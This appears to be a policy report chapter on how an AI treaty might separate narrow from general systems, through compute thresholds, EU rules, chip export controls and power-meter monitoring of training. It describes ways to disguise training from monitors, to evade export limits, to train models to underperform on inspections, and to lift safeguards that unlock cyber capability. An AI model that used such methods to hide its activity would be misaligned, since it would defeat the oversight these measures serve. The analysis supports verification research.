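A "general" system may be one that does many tasks well, one that learns new tasks easily, or one whose training covered a wide range of subjects. These properties often go together, but a system can have one without the others. A speech transcription model may have been trained on recordings about a wide range of subjects and still only transcribe. A game-playing system might learn any board game within an hour but be unable to do anything else.

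There is a fairly well-developed score for breadth of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

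*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a developer can't pass by choosing tasks its system happens to do well, because the list of abilities comes from an existing theory. It also notes that the score measures coverage of different domains, not how well a system copes with new conditions. The definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough. A treaty would have to specify this, because otherwise a model that only answers questions might score as high as one that carries out whole projects by itself.

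Critics have also attacked the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. It still earns nine points for its speed, although one may doubt that a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Reynolds thought many models of the time had roughly this weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score in which one severe weakness counts heavily. The choice of average can greatly change the result. A system that scores 80% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an ordinary average of 72%, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is zero.

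For a treaty, the ordinary average may be safer than a score that punishes weak spots. The latter better captures general intelligence, but it could be easier to cheat. A state could deliberately leave out long-term memory, pass the inspection and add the memory later. Reynolds notes that developers already compensate for missing memory with external stores that a model can search. Leaving out one ability lowers the ordinary average by ten points at most, but it can drastically lower a score that punishes weak spots.

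To apply either score, an inspector would have to run the full set of tests on the model itself, preferably without safeguards, because filters can make a broad model look narrow. The inspector would also need some assurance that the developer had not trained the model to do badly on the tests. The parties would then have to agree on a threshold. They would presumably want to cap some systems well below 100%, but the score doesn't show where the danger begins.

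Ability to learn is harder to score. An examiner could invent a task and count how many examples the model needs to reach a set standard. But the task has to be new to the model, so the examiner must either know what was in the training data or keep the task secret. A task may stop being secret once a developer's computers have run it, so examiners would need a steady supply of new ones.

Breadth of training has no obvious unit of measurement. An inspector could count subjects, languages or kinds of data, but would need the data itself or a summary that the developer had no chance to falsify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary could distinguish a model trained on weather records from one trained on the internet, but would be much less useful for detecting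 a small addition to the weather records.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a legal marker of generality now in use. It places duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that it could not feasibly list those tasks. Instead, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a quick test. A model presumptively counts as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

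- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication;
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

"Text" includes computer code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in around a week. At that rate, the chips would need about ten weeks for 10²³ FLOP and almost two years for 10²⁴.

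The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce almost any picture.

The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion *parameters* (the weights and similar adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

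C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (short pieces of text) that the model processes during training. The Commission applied this formula, or a similar calculation from chip usage, to eight widely used small models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another had 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. Of these two, only the smaller model counts as general-purpose under the quick test.

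Developers make these estimates themselves, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The true figure for the 600-million-parameter model could therefore be anywhere from 0.9 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²³, which could put it above or below the threshold.

The threshold also partly reflects whom the EU wanted to regulate. The draft guidelines had set it at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission explains that its original examples included several models below 10²³, but that universities and non-profit groups had trained these purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover. That is a sensible reason to exclude them, but it is unrelated to how general the models were.

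### Large models that are not general

The guidelines describe eight hypothetical kinds of model that use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but are not general if each does only the job its developer trained it for.

Two of the eight models, one that plays chess or video games and one that simulates the weather or another physical system, fail the language and image condition. According to the Commission, the other six meet both conditions. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, write music with lyrics, and produce sound effects. The quick test alone would therefore misclassify these six.

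Large protein models would probably belong with the weather models. A model that designs proteins in a sense produces text, because biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each building block. But the Commission seems to have had in mind text that people can use to ask a question or give an order, and nobody can use a protein sequence that way.

The guidelines correct such errors by allowing exceptions to the quick test. A model that passes is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality, and a model that fails is still general-purpose if it has significant generality.

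### How "significant generality" settles a dispute

Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a speech transcriber, and the Commission suspects the model can also answer questions. The company will argue the model falls under the exception. The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, so if the two still disagree, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

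The procedure is clear enough, but the guidelines don't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must perform them. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), Technology's Legal Edge complains that "significant generality" remains undefined, but suspects the Commission was vague on purpose, to allow for rapid change. The Commission says it may use standard tests of ability in future.

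The Commission's examples are of limited help because each one stipulates that the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, which is what the company and the Commission would dispute. The sound-effects model comes closest to illustrating a standard. It can produce speech, but the speech doesn't stay consistent over a short conversation, and the Commission treats it as too poor to count.

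A vague standard can work in the EU because the Commission has power over companies and a court can overrule the Commission. A treaty between rival states would probably have no such regulator or court. The states would argue over "significant generality" much as the parties to the ABM Treaty argued over "meaningful" ability.

The Act's definition also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. This is reasonable in a law about products, but it would be a large loophole in a treaty, because a state that wanted a capped system for its own use would not need to sell it.

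### Getting a narrow skill from broad training

A treaty that exempts narrow systems assumes developers can build good ones without first building general ones. Michaud and colleagues tested this assumption in an artificial setting where they could control exactly what a network learned.

Researchers gave small neural networks strings of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches that indicated which task to do. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. In the hard task, it had to do this for all sixteen of those positions combined. The hard task represents a narrow skill that someone wants, and the easy tasks represent the broader training around it.

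The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They also trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five tasks, so only a fifth of the examples were of the hard task. 27 of these networks learned it within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million.

The first group probably learned to do the four easy calculations and then combined the answers. A network trained only on the hard task has to learn a pattern across sixteen positions at once, with almost nothing to build on.

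Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that all skills are like this. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to train on a large collection of text. But they observe that the most competent systems in any domain tend to be general ones, and that developers who want a specialised model usually fine-tune a general model instead of training one from scratch. If many valuable skills depend on broad training, a developer might have to train a capped model to get a permitted one.

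An alternative is to start with a general model and cut it down. The researchers compared two ways of doing this. In *pruning*, they removed the parts of a network that seemed to matter least for the desired task, then retrained the rest. In *distillation*, they trained a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher".

They first tried pruning on networks that had learned two of the artificial hard tasks. The two skills often shared parts of the network. Even after the researchers removed as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a small amount of retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. Pruning worked better when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer parts. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

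They then tried to turn a general language model with about a billion parameters into a specialist in the programming language Python. For the same amount of data and final size, pruning and retraining worked better than distillation or training from scratch. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate Python section that a developer could keep on its own.

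The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what else their Python models could do. That question matters more for a treaty, as it did for SALT II's tankers. A pruned model may be smaller and excellent at Python but still retain a fair amount of chemistry knowledge.

Whether developers can make narrow models as strong as general ones may depend on how general models work. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the useful ones. If it applies a single method to everything, extracting one skill might mean taking the whole method, and the resulting model would not be very narrow.

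### Training compute as a marker

Compute is the most popular candidate because general ability has so far required a lot of it, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But using compute to judge generality leads to errors in both directions. The Commission's weather model is narrow but uses a great deal of compute, and distillation can produce a broad model with little compute.

A student model with a billion parameters, trained on five trillion tokens, would use 3 × 10²² FLOP by the Commission's formula, less than a third of the threshold. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher, even if it was a thousand times as much. The student may inherit a good part of the teacher's breadth, in which case it could still be general-purpose under the exception, but somebody would have to test it to find out.

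A treaty could close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Inspectors would then have to know which teacher each student imitated. But anyone can download the weights of many teacher models, and students carry no reliable label identifying their teacher.

A fixed threshold also permits increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would also cover a larger number of narrow models.

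Nobody can tell from a finished model how much compute was used to train it. An outsider has to detect the training while it is happening, through the chips and electricity it uses.

### Training data and architecture

Variety of training data is more relevant to a treaty, since a model trained only on weather records will not write a contract. But varied data does not always produce a general model. The speech transcriber was trained on recordings of people discussing all kinds of subjects, yet it learned only one task. If Michaud and colleagues are right, some developers may also need varied data to teach a single narrow skill, so an inspector who found varied data would not know whether the developer wanted a general model or a good narrow one.

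A general model and a narrow one can have the same *architecture*, which is the way a model's parts are arranged and connected. Most large language models use the same family of designs, called transformers, but narrow models can use it too. Michaud and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Llama 3, Meta's general language model, on nothing except Python, so only the data made them narrow.

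A new architecture can still matter for a treaty because it can change how much compute developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factof about seven, or around two years of normal progress in one step. A treaty might therefore restrict new architectures to keep its compute threshold effective, even though architecture is useless for telling narrow models from general ones.

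### Language and actions

People who can use a product will easily notice if it produces language. Showing that a system *can't* produce language is harder, because its owner decides which outputs to show. A farming company could send its drone photographs to a general assistant and return only the plant count. To the farmer, that service would look exactly like the crop counter.

Robots make the problem worse. Suppose a company takes a general model that can describe photographs and answer questions about them, and fine-tunes it to turn camera images into arm movements for packing boxes. The controller produces only joint angles, so it fails the language half of the Commission's quick test. But its weights may retain much of what the general model learned. Someone with access to them might restore its ability to produce language with modest further training, much as Michaud and colleagues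 restored unwanted skills in their pruned networks.

Counting the actions a system can take is no more reliable. A packing arm can move in many directions but is good at only one job. A chat assistant produces only words, but these can include computer code, or instructions that a person or another machine will carry out. The owner can also use ordinary software to connect the assistant to a web browser or a bank account without changing the model.

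The five candidates fare as follows on the four questions from the bomber treaties. "Reverse" here means turning a permitted narrow system into a capped general one.

| Candidate marker | Visible? | Ability depends on it? | Slow and conspicuous to reverse? | Whole type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, while training is under way | Mostly, but a student can borrow from its teacher | Often from scratch, not with distillation | Only exact copies |
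| Variety of training data | No | Usually | Depends on how much new data the model needs | Only exact copies |
| Language output | Only if the owner offers it | Often | No, if the owner merely hid it | No |
| Architecture | No | No | No | Yes, but narrow and general models share it |
| Range of actions | Partly, for robots | No | No; software can add tools | No |

Training compute is the best of the five marks, despite its errors, because it is the only one that general ability depends on and that outsiders have some chance of detecting. Variety of data, the closest alternative, fails only because outsiders can't see it, so it could become more useful if a treaty gave inspectors access to the training files.

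### How draft treaties exempt narrow systems

Most draft treaties have also settled on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more detailed. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

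No inspector could safely test for that. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the training:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
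| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

None of these limits depends on breadth, so a weather model and a chatbot that use the same compute start out under the same rule. All eight of the small models the Commission examined would fall in the middle band.

The coalition's technical body could exempt narrow systems separately, by authorising "specific carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considered safe. A carveout could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or make approval the default in the middle band. Either the United States or China could veto a carveout.

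The MIRI draft reverses the EU's burden of proof. In the EU, a developer may use 10²⁴ FLOP or more on a weather model without taking on the obligations of a general-purpose model provider, unless the model turns out to be general. Under the draft, the developer of a larger weather model would need permission first. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a laboratory that trained a very large protein model without permission could not defend itself by explaining the model's purpose.

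The drafters accept false positives in order to miss fewer violations, as the negotiators of SALT II did with the type rule for MIRVs. This is reasonable if, as the drafters believe, one missed violation could kill everyone. A government that thought the danger smaller would probably find the harm to science and medicine too great.

The carve-outs have a weakness of their own, because they describe a system's purpose rather than its capabilities. "Medical technology" could include a program that reads X-rays, but also a general assistant that a company has fine-tuned to advise doctors. The technical body would have to examine each application to tell which it was. The draft enables the body's staff to do this by requiring developers to hand over their training code, let staff see the data and supply the finished model on request. In effect, the exemption for narrow systems relies on inspection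 rather than any outward marker.

The draft partly avoids the problem of needing a capped model to make a permitted one, because it lets people keep using existing general models, many of which anyone can download. A developer could prune one of these for a narrow purpose and retrain it within the 10²³ limit.

Small students remain the hardest case. The EU's quick test would miss the billion-parameter student that used 3 × 10²² FLOP, but under the MIRI draft its developer would need approval. If the developer trained it on 1.5 trillion tokens instead of five, it would use only 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and avoid both. Scher and colleagues think that models of this size have been harmless so far, but expect to have to keep checking because better training methods could change that.

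## Markers in chips and data centres

Training compute was the best mark of generality because it leaves physical evidence: somebody has to buy chips, house them and supply them with electricity. Of the main inputs to AI (chips, data and algorithms), only chips are physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips easier to control.

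Nuclear inspection gives this approach some support. Baker explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because both metals are rare and emit radiation. Advanced chips are also hard to make, and a state can't build them in secret very quickly. But an unplugged chip emits nothing that would help anyone find it.

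The comparison with bombers is weaker because a bomb bay has little use except dropping bombs, whereas an AI chip multiplies and adds numbers, which is equally useful for forecasting weather, answering questions or guiding a missile. A hardware marker may therefore show how much computing an owner can do, but not what the computing is for.

### American export rules and the speed of a chip's links

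American export law has tried out several hardware markers. On 7 October 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recounts, this Commerce Department agency (BIS) issued new controls on advanced computing chips, which it aimed mainly at China. A chip came under the main control if it met two conditions:

- a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number;
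- links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second.

The links mattered because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers divide the training among many chips, which have to exchange results constantly and sit idle if the data arrives late. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast links as essential for training frontier systems with current techniques. Link speed was close to a functionally related observable difference, because it was a published specification and the ability the US government wanted to limit seemed to depend on it.

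Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, changed its products to fit the rule. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full processing performance for AI work.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general language model trained on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's technical report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the European guidelines, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty.

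The 2022 rule relied on the inference that a chip with slower links would be much less useful for training a leading model. This was wrong for at least two reasons. The cut affected only the fastest links, which connect chips inside a server, and traffic between servers already used a slower network that Nvidia hadn't changed. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the training so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The slower links probably delayed DeepSeek somewhat and required a good deal of engineering, but they didn't stop it from training the model.

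### Processing performance and the H20

In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and required a licence for any chip with a processing performance (now called *total processing performance*, or TPP) of 4,800 or more. This covered the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a limit on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that were each below the TPP limit.

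Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a lower tier of controls that began at 2,400. The table gives approximate figures for these chips and for the H200, a later model.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
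| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which suited it to inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each one. *History Rhymes* (2025), a study of how companies train language models, notes that memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can write. BIS had used processing performance to judge how useful a chip would be for advanced AI, but it was the wrong measure for inference.

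According to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), Washington restricted the H20 in 2025 and allowed some deliveries again from that August. In December, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) carried out this policy in January. It had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but it now considers applications case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change added memory speed to the markers but also opened the way for a chip with more than three times the TPP that triggered a licence requirement in 2023. It reflected a different trade policy, not new evidence about what the hardware could do. By 17 November, Nvidia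 had stopped shipping H200s to China under licence, and China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### From the chip to the customer

A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

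The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked sites (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million. But DeepSeek could have stayed under the threshold with 750 H800s and, at the same efficiency, done the same training in about five months instead of two.

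The new rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. According to Financiarul, systems that generate new text or images don't qualify. Because a recommender and a chatbot can run on identical chips, BIS can't tell from the hardware whether the exemption applies.

Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need authorisation if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' identities. American rules therefore still use hardware features to decide which chips to control, but depend on paperwork to establish who is using them and why.

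### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also tried making a chip respond to the computation it is running. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to video-game players. Mining meant repeating one publicly known calculation as fast as possible. The RTX 3060 card, launched that February, came with software that detected features of this calculation and roughly halved the mining speed, while games ran normally.

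The limiter first failed within about a month, when Nvidia mistakenly released software that disabled it on some cards. Nvidia later put improved limiters on several other models, but miners recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

This should have been an easy case, because the forbidden work was a single fixed calculation. AI training varies much more, and a government would have more resources than the miners did. The miners also owned the cards and could experiment on them freely. Proposals for chips that attest to their own work are meant to address this weakness.

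### Size, power and cooling

A large data centre is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The research organisation Epoch AI uses such pictures, along with permits and company statements, to estimate how much power a site can use. Companies are planning the largest new AI sites at about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) each, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

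Power capacity is a good marker of scale, since a site can't run more chips than it can power and cool, but it doesn't show what the chips are being used for. An H100 might need about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have used around 3 megawatts, or about 0.3% of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site. A training run of that size could take place inside a very large site without visibly changing the buildings, or in a small data centre that nobody had reason to watch.

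Harack and colleagues expect states observing from outside to learn only broad facts about each other's activities, such as how much they invest in chips and power. To be cautious, they also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. A treaty would then also have to cover small data centres, which are harder to find.

Inspectors inside the building could examine the cables. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that training a large model involves thousands of chips with fast links between them, whereas efficient inference needs only dozens or a few hundred. They suggest arranging chips in small groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Physical inspections and cameras could confirm the arrangement.

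The 2022 export rule still allowed the H800, whose links were fast enough for training. A treaty could be stricter and require far slower links between pods. This would do little harm to a chat service, because pods that serve users exchange little more than text.

### Recognising training from power use

A meter on the power supply might show what the chips are doing. Each round of ordinary training has three steps: producing an output, working out how each weight contributed to the error, and updating the weights. Inference uses only the first step.

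In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because it draws less power than the other steps.

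They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary inference. An extra rule that looked for the brief drop in power during an update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

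Chips also have built-in sensors, which take fewer resources to use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine measurements from these sensors every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect.

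About 3% of the innocent runs looked like training, so a company that ran 10,000 such jobs could expect around 300 false accusations. The operator's own software also reads these sensors, so a dishonest operator could report false values unless the chip prevented it.

A verifier could record the permitted work and investigate anything different, instead of building a classifier to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training samples, including disguised ones. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

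The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is weak evidence for a rate, and a verifier could require stronger signs before investigating. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs and gave no sign of a problem.

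### One meter for a whole site

A treaty would be easier to negotiate if inspectors could put one meter on a building's power supply without touching the chips. Training can be visible at this level because thousands of chips work in step, drawing a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle of about a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino et al., 2026) reports measurements from cloud data centres that are consistent with this. Training came within about 3% of the maximum rated power because its peaks coincided, whereas inference left about 21% unused.

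Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training in power use, even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a small test, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93% more compute.

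All the power data in this study came from a simulation, and the researchers had not checked the inference part against real measurements. Their program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, has a similar rhythm. An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries, which some data centres may install anyway to protect the electricity grid.

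Nor can a power meter measure precisely how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

E = r × C + E₀

E is the energy the meter records, C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The verifier wants to know C but sees only E. The operator can change r considerably, for example by using numbers with fewer bits, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

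Suppose the declared work on a chip could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation and takes up half the chip's capacity. If it actually uses 1.0, the operator has 0.4 spare units for each declared operation. Hidden work at 0.8 units per operation could then take up a quarter of the chip's capacity (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8) without pushing total energy use above the plausible range for the declared work.

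The researchers calculated that, in the worst case for Nvidia A100s, a meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule they tested hid at least 41%. A verifier with extra powers, such as repeating the declared work under observed conditions, could reduce the worst case to about 6%.

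The table applies the four questions from the bomber treaties to these hardware features. The answers are judgements. "Reverse" means using permitted hardware for capped work.

| Candidate marker | Visible? | Ability depends on it? | Slow and conspicuous to reverse? | Whole type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's link speed | Yes, in specifications | Partly; software can compensate | No, if the limit is mild | Yes |
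| A chip's processing performance | Yes, in specifications | Yes, for speed | No; the owner can add chips or wait longer | Yes |
| A site's power and cooling | Yes, from orbit | Yes, for scale | Slow to expand, but the existing chips can change jobs at once | No, each site separately |
| Slow links between pods | To inspectors | Yes, for most large training today | Fairly, if cameras watch the cables | No, each site separately |
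| Rhythm of power use | With a trusted meter | Usually | No; the work can change in seconds | No |

### Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

Power meters and pods are meant to separate training from inference, but developers increasingly combine training and inference. In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from its own attempts. For example, it might try a mathematics problem many times while a program checks the answers. The developer's computers then adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. Producing the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training.

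Producing the attempts can take up most of the time. *History Rhymes* reports that this took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller shares in its own tests, 49% and 58%, but producing attempts was still the longest phase.

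Developers generate these attempts with the same software that serves customers. The two workloads may still look different, because a chat service receives requests throughout the day, whereas reinforcement learning has traditionally worked in rounds. The weights could not change until the model had finished its longest attempt, so many chips sat idle at the end of each round. A power meter might detect that pattern. But *ReFlow* (2026) describes newer systems that produce attempts and update weights at the same time on separate hardware. Developers are doing this to save money, but reducing the idle time also removes a possible marker.

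When reinforcement learning produces attempts and updates weights on separate hardware, the chips that produce attempts never perform the update that Gargiulo and Kulp found recognisable. A monitor would label their work as inference, which is technically correct. Only the smaller group of chips that updates the weights would look like training. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't show how well a monitor would classify it.

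Limiting the links between pods would not help much either, because the pods that produce attempts can work separately, and only the chips that update the weights need fast links to one another.

The traffic between the two groups might be more revealing. Chips that produce attempts need new weights repeatedly, whereas a chat service might run the same weights for weeks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose tamper-evident devices that record samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. They warn that operators may encrypt this data, but encryption doesn't hide its volume. Regular large transfers to every pod could therefore be suspicious, although an operator might shrink them by sending only the changes to the weights.

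A treaty that capped training but permitted inference would also have to specify whether the attempts count as training or inference. If they count as inference, a developer could do most of the computing for a capped model without using its training allowance. If they count as training, inspectors would have to find out whether the model later learned from an answer, even though the chip that generated the answer does the same work either way.

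## How easily a permitted model becomes a capped one

Even a perfect monitor of large training runs would not solve the upgrade problem, because turning a permitted model into a capped one may take little or no further training. As with the Backfire bomber, some upgrades to an AI model take far fewer resources than others, and these are the ones outsiders are least likely to notice.

| Route | What changes | Rough cost to the owner | What outsiders might see |
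|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting safeguards | Filters and access rules | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless they are customers |
| Adding tools or running time | The software around the model | Up to a few hundred dollars per attempt | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, slightly | Under $100 for the small models that researchers have tried | A few chips busy for some hours |
| Retraining | All the weights | About $75,000 for a small language model, millions for a large one | Chips and power use, if the model is large |

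### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released an earlier pair the same way in June.

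Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate AI model. That model uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead, so Fable's results on cyber tasks are nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8.

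Without safeguards, the same weights do much better. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5, a different Anthropic model, succeeded in 131.

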